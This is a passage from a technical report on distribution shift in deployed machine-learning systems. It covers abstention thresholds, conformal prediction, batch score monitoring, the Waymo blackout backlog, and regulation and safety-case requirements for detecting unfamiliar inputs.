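| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

With new users, the main problem was missing data, which a count measures directly, and every further refusal helped. When Doku trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones, refusing more than about 10% made the remainder worse, and at 15% it was worse than answering everything. Doku attributes this to changes in users' taste in films, which the length of a rating history doesn't measure.

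Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not fix this. With 15% refused, the average error was 1.032 with the updated thresholds and 1.028 with the old ones. The recency of the ratings was a better measure of confidence than their number, and disagreement within an ensemble was the best measure. Doku also trained a classifier to predict which ratings the model would get badly wrong. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on the later ratings.

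The differences in the table are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from one way of splitting one dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* supports the finding with satellite-image models. It reports that refusing the least confident 10% of answers made the models more accurate on clean images, but that this gain fell to zero as distortion increased and turned negative for the most overconfident models.

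Even where refusal works as intended, it may leave few cases to automate. Doku also tested a system that assigns hospital patients to one of twelve care pathways. It was right for 34.8% of 10,000 stays. Raising the confidence threshold always raised accuracy, but the system reached 86.4% only by refusing 92% of the stays, and 98.6% only by refusing more than 99%.

### False alarms and the people who check them

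The same threshold that protects the factory from unfamiliar parts also stops familiar ones. Suppose the engineers set it to accept 95% of familiar parts, and the score then lets through 30% of unfamiliar parts (an FPR95 of 30%). By the earlier estimate, 150 of the day's 50,000 parts are unfamiliar:

familiar parts flagged: 5% × 49,850 ≈ 2,493

unfamiliar parts flagged: 70% × 150 = 105

The inspectors receive about 2,600 parts, of which 4% are unfamiliar, and another 45 unfamiliar parts never reach them. Even a score that caught all 150 unfamiliar parts would raise that share to only 5.7% if it sent the same number of familiar parts for review, because familiar parts outnumber unfamiliar ones by more than 300 to one. Accepting 99.5% of familiar parts would cut these false alarms to about 250. If the score still caught 40% of the unfamiliar parts, they would make up about a fifth of the parts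 sent for review, but the other 90 would be missed.

Whether the reviews are worth their cost depends on how common unfamiliar parts are. The 2,600 reviews cost 5,200 euros. If the classifier would have missorted all 105 unfamiliar parts at 100 euros each, the reviews save 10,500 euros. With only 15 unfamiliar parts a day, the factory would spend about 5,000 euros to save about 1,000, plus whatever the inspectors save by catching ordinary mistakes in the tray.

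This calculation assumes that inspectors stay alert. At 30 seconds a part, 2,600 parts take almost 22 hours of work, and an inspector sees about 24 familiar parts for each unfamiliar one. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, cite studies in which operators who received too many false alarms began to ignore them or switched the warning off. If hurried inspectors overlook 40% of the unfamiliar parts in the tray, they stop 63 a day instead of 105. The engineers can estimate the share that inspectors overlook by slipping a few parts with known damage into the tray.

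### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to choose a threshold with a stated error rate. Suppose the factory sets aside 999 labelled photographs and wants an error rate of 1%. For each photograph, the engineers compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. They then take the 990th smallest of these 999 numbers. If it is 0.93, then for a new photograph the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 7%. If the classifier gives 95% to good, 4% to scratched and 1% to dented, only "good" remains, and the arm can act. If it gives 60%, 38% and 2%, both "good" and "scratched" remain, and the part goes to an inspector.

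The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that all possible orders of arrival for the 1,000 photographs are equally likely. The new photograph's number is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so there is a 99% chance that it is among the 990 smallest and the correct label is in the set. This holds even if the classifier is poor or uncalibrated, but a poor classifier leaves more labels in the set, so more parts go to the inspectors.

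The 99% is an average over all parts, so accuracy can be lower for some groups of parts. If only half the parts get a single label, all the failures could fall in that half, and the arm would be wrong on 2% of those parts. If 1% of parts are dented, the system could miss every dent and still meet the 99% guarantee. The engineers can prevent that by setting a separate threshold for each class, provided they have enough held-out examples of dented parts.

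None of the classifier's labels is right for a cracked part, so no set of them can contain the right one. The engineers can instead apply the same ranking argument to an unfamiliarity score, which guarantees that the system flags, on average, no more than a chosen percentage of familiar parts, such as 5%. This guarantee does not limit how many cracked parts the system fails to flag.

An operator can use a related method to limit the error rate among accepted answers. In the ShiftGuard study, Gogulapati fixed up to 21 candidate thresholds for each score in advance. He counted how many of up to 1,000 held-out images each threshold accepted and how many of those the classifier got wrong, then computed an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted images. He set the limits wide enough that they would all hold at once with 95% confidence, across all 315 combinations of score, threshold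 and sample size. He then used the threshold that accepted the most images among those with a limit below 5%. With entropy as the score, the system answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

Small held-out sets make such certificates hard to obtain. If a threshold accepts m images with no mistakes, the upper limit u on the error rate satisfies (1 − u)ᵐ = δ, where δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. With one threshold and δ = 5%, the factory would need 598 accepted photographs with no mistakes to certify an error rate below 0.5%. Spreading the 5% over 315 combinations, as Gogulapati did, raises the number of photographs needed to about 1,750.

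### What weighting can restore after a shift

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. If only the mix of inputs changes, weighting can restore a conformal guarantee. The engineers give each held-out photograph the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

and choose the threshold from the weighted numbers. Suppose 10% of the held-out photographs are dim, and half of the new ones are. Each dim photograph then gets a weight of 5 and each bright one a weight of 0.56. The price is precision, because 1,000 photographs weighted like this are worth only about 360 equally weighted ones.

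Weighting cannot correct for dim photographs or cracks if the held-out set has no examples of them. It also does not help when the customer tightens the specification, because the correct labels change while every weight stays at 1. The weights are also estimates, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that a guarantee covering every possible shift must either assume something about the shift or allow the system to refuse. A system that may refuse can meet the guarantee by refusing everything, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows that this can happen in practice. It tested language models that make classification decisions, with a target error rate of 5%. Rules that used only familiar data to certify a confidence threshold usually found none they could certify, and they answered 0.0% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. On two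 of the datasets, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so a less cautious rule would have given many wrong answers.

### Monitoring batches of scores

A change in the inputs may be obvious across a thousand photographs even when it can't be seen in one. Sun and Lampert's KS(conf) looks for such changes by comparing the confidence scores from a recent batch with scores recorded when conditions were known to be normal. It needs no labels and no access to the inside of the network.

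While an expert is present to confirm that everything is normal, the engineers record the scores of n photographs and sort them. This gives a function F that converts any score into its position in the normal range, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In normal operation, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each later batch of m photographs, the system computes the positions, sorts them as z₁ to zₘ, and finds the largest gap between them and an even spread:

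KS = the largest value, over all k, of zₖ − (k − 1)/m and k/m − zₖ

It raises an alarm if KS exceeds approximately √(−0.5 ln(α/2)/m), where α is the chance of a false alarm in a normal batch.

Suppose four parts have positions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. All four fall in the lower half of the normal range, where only half would be expected, so the largest gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α at 0.1%, the threshold for four parts is about 0.97, so a gap of 0.5 could easily be chance. For the roughly 2,000 parts that pass the camera in an hour, the threshold is 0.044, and the same pattern would set off the alarm. Testing every hour would produce a false alarm about once every six weeks.

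Sun and Lampert showed animals of new classes to five networks trained on ImageNet. The distribution of scores changed so little that no threshold on a single image's score could flag the new animals at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the rate for familiar images. By the same argument, the AUROC could not exceed 0.68. KS(conf) avoids this limit by comparing the scores of a whole batch with those of familiar images. A gap of 0.1 between the two cumulative score curves is nearly useless for judging one image, but it is more than twice the detection threshold for a batch of 2,000. Sun and Lampert report that KS(conf) reliably detected changed conditions, including some that other tests missed. It can also detect a camera that keeps sending the same picture, which no test of single images can do if the picture looks normal.

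KS(conf) is better at detecting the ageing lamp than the cracked part. If 0.3% of parts are unfamiliar, they can move the curve by at most 0.003, and the threshold falls that low only with batches of more than 420,000 parts, which is more than eight days' production. The test cannot detect the tightened specification, because that does not change the scores. It also assumes that parts are independent, so a burr that marks 40 parts in a row makes false alarms more likely. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed; the classifier may not be making more mistakes.

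### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate how much accuracy a classifier has lost after its inputs change. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled familiar data to set a threshold. If the classifier is right about 99% of held-out parts, the threshold is the score that 99% of those parts exceed. If only 96% of next month's parts exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 96%. Another method measures how often different networks give the same answer to unlabelled inputs, and relies on agreement falling as accuracy falls.

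Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracy, and counted a method as effective if this exceeded 0.7. These are some of the results:

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
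| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camera traps, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, hardest group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial distortions, which most earlier studies had used to test them. They did worst on groups of inputs for which a misleading cue fails. In a collection of portraits where most blond people are women, for example, networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so every method based on confidence overestimates accuracy on this group. On the tumour patches, estimated accuracy was negatively correlated with actual accuracy, so choosing the model with the best estimate would tend to pick a bad one. Agreement may have failed there because, as the earlier studies of the accuracy line found, accuracy at the new hospital did not follow accuracy at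 the old ones.

A high correlation is also of limited use to the factory, because it shows only that a method ranks models correctly, and the factory needs to know the actual accuracy of its one model. Inspectors could estimate this by checking 400 randomly chosen parts a day, which would cost 800 euros. If the accuracy is 97%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points for one day and 0.6 for a week. A random sample would also include parts that the classifier scored highly, which never reach the tray of flagged parts.

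### The San Francisco power cut

Every rule so far assumes that a review is available and takes the same resources however many inputs need one. But at the retinal clinics in Thailand, refused patients had nowhere convenient to go. A distribution shift makes this problem worse because it sends many inputs to the same few reviewers at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

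Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to its state regulator that some signals had failed by noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that not all of the stops involved dark signals.

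Other accounts reported the number of stops as a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled ones. Neither figure can be right if Waymo's count of 829 is correct. The consequences were still serious. The SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so the hotline, a second fallback, failed as well as the first.

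The cars recognised the dark signals and behaved as designed, so this was not a classifier's confident mistake. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would explain. He also noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered them would have mattered.

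Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Neither of Waymo's accounts of the power cut gives the number of requests for help, so the request rates here are invented. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. Those requests keep 50 assistants busy. If 800 of the cars start asking every ten minutes, the work requires about 117, and the queue grows until so many cars are waiting for an answer that few are left to make new requests. The SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

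Waymo wrote that it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new and was now adjusting them to its current size. It has added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. Chow's rule supports this kind of change. If waiting raises the cost of a factory review from 2 euros to 10, the threshold falls from 98% to 90%. But the cars then get fewer human checks when conditions are unusual. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants' answers prevented a mistake, a figure also missing from Waymo's accounts. KQED later reported another traffic breakdown involving Waymo's cars, on 4 July 2026.

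Remote assistants can also be wrong. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a query from a Waymo car, which then passed a school bus with its stop arms still extended.

### Planning for a full queue

The factory's three inspectors can check about 2,900 parts in a shift, enough for the usual 2,600. If the lamp dims and the system flags 20% of parts instead of 5%, about 10,000 parts reach the tray each day and some 7,000 go unchecked. The engineers need to decide beforehand how to handle that backlog. Raising the accepted risk would clear the tray by letting through the parts that the system was least sure about. Storing the flagged parts in crates until someone has replaced the lamp costs little, and the company can stop the belt if the crates run out. A car waiting at a junction can't set its decision aside in the same way, so its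 operator needs either enough staff for the busiest hour or a way for the car to leave the road without human help.

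## What regulation, safety standards and practice require before deployment

No general law requires the factory to plan for parts its classifier cannot recognise. The strictest legal requirements apply to systems that could injure people or affect their rights, and even these rarely refer directly to unfamiliar inputs.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its data and robustness requirements only to "high-risk" systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device. Or it can pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in an area that the Act lists, such as employment, education or law enforcement.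 The factory's sorter probably meets neither condition. Software that screens retinas would probably meet the first, and software that ranks employees for promotion the second.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. For the listed areas, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

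*Article 10* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The start-up that compared older patients' blood with students' blood would not have met this requirement. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying, but they can only find gaps they think to look for.

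The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Nolte and colleagues conclude that this duty corresponds to what researchers call robustness to distribution shift, such as the change in images when a hospital gets a new X-ray machine. They don't read "as resilient as possible" as a demand for perfection, because other articles tie the duty to the system's purpose and the state of the art and allow an acceptable risk to remain.

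The Act does not define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean low variance in performance over time, but a classifier that performed equally badly every month would pass that test. They also point out that the choice of accuracy metric can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose 1% of the factory's parts are dented and the classifier normally catches 90% of them. If dim light makes it miss every dent and nothing else changes, overall accuracy drops by only 0.9 percentage points.

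Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A model can affect its own data even if it doesn't keep learning, as with the factory's forecast of dented parts. Nolte and colleagues think the general duty of accuracy may require developers to deal with these cases too.

Under Article 15, a developer can meet part of the robustness duty with "backup or fail-safe plans", without making the classifier more accurate. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, mentions mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it runs "outside certain predetermined boundaries". This is the Act's closest wording to OOD detection, but it is only an example of what developers might do, and recitals are not strictly binding.

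Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reads the duty more strictly. Its *Robustness guideline* (2025), which is also not binding, states that a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the domain set by its intended purpose. It recommends alerts when robustness is in doubt, and an automatic shutdown if nobody responds within a safe time.

One of the guideline's worked examples is a system that helps the police identify false crime reports. To test it, the developers randomly change 5% of the words in known reports and check that the classifications stay stable. This measures stability on reports similar to the known ones, but doesn't show how the system would treat a new kind of crime. The guideline also tells developers to assume that the content of reports will change over time. In the example, police officers record the correct answer when they notice a mistake,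 and the developers use these corrections in later training, but the corrections can't include mistakes that officers miss.

### Standards that are not yet written

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act provides no metrics or thresholds for robustness. They argue that a usable requirement must state which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and under which changes. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop looking for shoplifters may prefer to tolerate false alerts. When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, which defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No classifier can do that if its inputs may include things that none of its labels describe.

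Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard on quality management as published and those on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development.

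An earlier draft standard covered robustness and accuracy together. The separate project on robustness began only on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body. That left less than 16 months before the first high-risk deadline.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has concentrated on changes that manufacturers make to a model. Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application. The retrained model must pass tests the manufacturer specified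 in advance. Such tests could have caught the damage that routine fine-tuning did to the camera-trap model.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance after release, including the effects of changes in its input data. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure performance in actual use, which suggests that it had not settled on a method. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers seeking approval have good reason to follow it.

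### Cars and aircraft

The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws of those sectors. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when software misreads the scene from a working camera. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It requires developers to test the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk to an acceptable level. They must also search for unknown ones, for instance by driving in varied traffic, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

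ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the suitability of its training and test data, and continued checks after release. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to design systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the stated operating limits, in both range and distribution. A range check would catch a brightness level that never occurred in training, and a distribution check might also catch an unusual combination of ordinary values.

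### How a safety case uses OOD detection

Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe how OOD detection can support this argument from the first specification to daily operation.

The engineers begin with a measurable requirement, such as catching at least 90% of a defined set of unfamiliar inputs while flagging no more than 2% of familiar ones. During data collection, they can use detection methods to find parts of the operational design domain with few examples, and to remove examples that don't belong. Before release, independent testers look for regions where the model's performance is below the safety threshold. The team then collects more data or narrows the conditions in which the system may run. In the factory, narrowing the conditions could mean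 stopping the belt when the lamp falls below 90% of its nominal brightness.

During operation, a monitor has to detect sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and slow ones, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. An alert might call a person, switch the system to a fallback with reduced performance, or start retraining. If the operating conditions have changed permanently, the engineers must revise the safety case as well as the model.

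Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can lead to dangerous mistakes. A flag can show only that the evidence in the safety case may not apply to the flagged input.

A detector must also flag an unfamiliar input early enough for the system to respond safely. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long detection takes, and even fewer report the worst-case time. In a car, a detector that usually responds in a tenth of a second is of little use if it sometimes takes three seconds.

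### What a test without failures proves

Part of the evidence in a safety case may be a series of trials in which nothing went wrong. The formula for certifying a confidence threshold also gives the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 parts without a mistake, the factory can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.01%. One mistake in n parts would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two to about 6.3/n.

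For rare but severe failures, the required number of trials becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The developers would also have to keep the software unchanged, or explain why the earlier miles still count.

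The bound covers only the conditions in the trials. Suppose 300 of the factory's 30,000 parts were classified under a dim lamp. With so few trials, the error rate for parts under that lamp could be as high as 1%. If half of next month's parts are classified under it, the overall error rate could reach about 0.5%, which is 50 times the original bound. If none of the 30,000 parts was cracked, the trials put no limit on the error rate for cracked parts. Hodge and colleagues doubt that probabilistic assessment can establish good coverage when there are so many rare scenarios.

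A run-time monitor helps keep the system within the tested conditions, but the inputs it misses can still raise the error rate. Suppose 0.3% of parts come from outside those conditions, the monitor lets through 30% of them, and the classifier gets all of these wrong. These errors add 0.09 percentage points to the error rate, nine times the bound the trials established.

### Whether better metrics mean a more reliable system

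Nobody can sample every condition, and an article from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives reasons to doubt that good results on several different tests will carry over to untested ones. It discusses a comparison by Corso and colleagues, who scored each model on five properties: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on shifted data, resistance to deliberately altered inputs, calibration and OOD detection. The tasks were recognising animals, detecting cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite pictures.

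Almost every change to the models or their training improved only one property. For example, adding edited copies of the training pictures affected robustness to moderate shifts but did not clearly improve calibration or OOD detection. CSET infers that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve either. It advises regulators against relying on a single specification or test for reliability, and recommends deciding which properties matter for each use.

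The study did not follow any deployed systems, so using the measured properties to predict real-world performance is an extrapolation. The accuracy line also shows that two of the five properties, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, can rise together on some datasets. CSET finds the properties' independence encouraging, because developers can combine several improvements if improving one property does not damage the others. Pretraining, the main exception to the general pattern, raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data.

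The combined score is a poor basis for approving a system because it is the average of the five property scores. A system that scores 0 on out-of-distribution detection and 1 on the other four properties averages 0.8, the same as a system that scores 0.8 on all five, but it may be useless at recognising a new kind of tumour.

### How deployment teams handle shift

Teams that run machine learning systems often treat distribution shift as a maintenance problem. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Andrei Paleyes, Raoul-Gabriel Urma and Neil Lawrence reviewed published case studies and found that changes in the data were one of many difficulties, which arose at every stage from collecting data to monitoring and updating the finished model.

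For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who worked on applications such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. Those who discussed slow, expected changes in the data were not very worried, because they retrained their models often. Retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months. Engineers also kept older or simpler models ready as fallbacks and added hand-written rules to block known mistakes. Some received so many data alerts that they ignored them.

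Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and tools have changed since 2022. But the engineers' confidence in retraining seems reasonable where they soon learn the correct answers. A company that predicts ad clicks learns within minutes whether someone clicked, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a scan showed an early tumour, and its model can repeat the same mistake in the meantime.

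### The case against a general requirement

Many systems run profitably without detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a film recommender makes an unsuitable suggestion, the viewer picks another film, and human review would cost more than the mistake. Other operators can control the inputs instead. The factory could enclose the camera, replace the lamp on a schedule and require its steel supplier to announce changes. These measures might prevent more errors than a detector and cost less.

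The cost of an error largely determines whether a detector is worth having. With the factory's earlier threshold and costs, the detector saves money overall if more than about 73 unfamiliar parts arrive each day, not counting any ordinary mistakes it catches. If a wrongly sorted part costs 10 euros instead of 100, the break-even number rises to almost 900.

Weak performance also does not necessarily keep a system out of use. Many organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model four years after the Michigan researchers published poor results for it. In practice, therefore, a system does not have to be robust to be used at scale, although this does not show whether those hospitals made a good choice.

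The argument from profit is weakest when a system's errors harm someone other than its operator. Nolte and colleagues cite the impact assessment for the AI Act, in which the European Commission accepted that companies would have to make sure their products work anyway. The Commission still wanted legal requirements, to make substandard operators improve. After the false gun alert at Kenwood High School, police handcuffed a student. An operator that counts only its own reviews and refunds would leave that harm out of its calculation.
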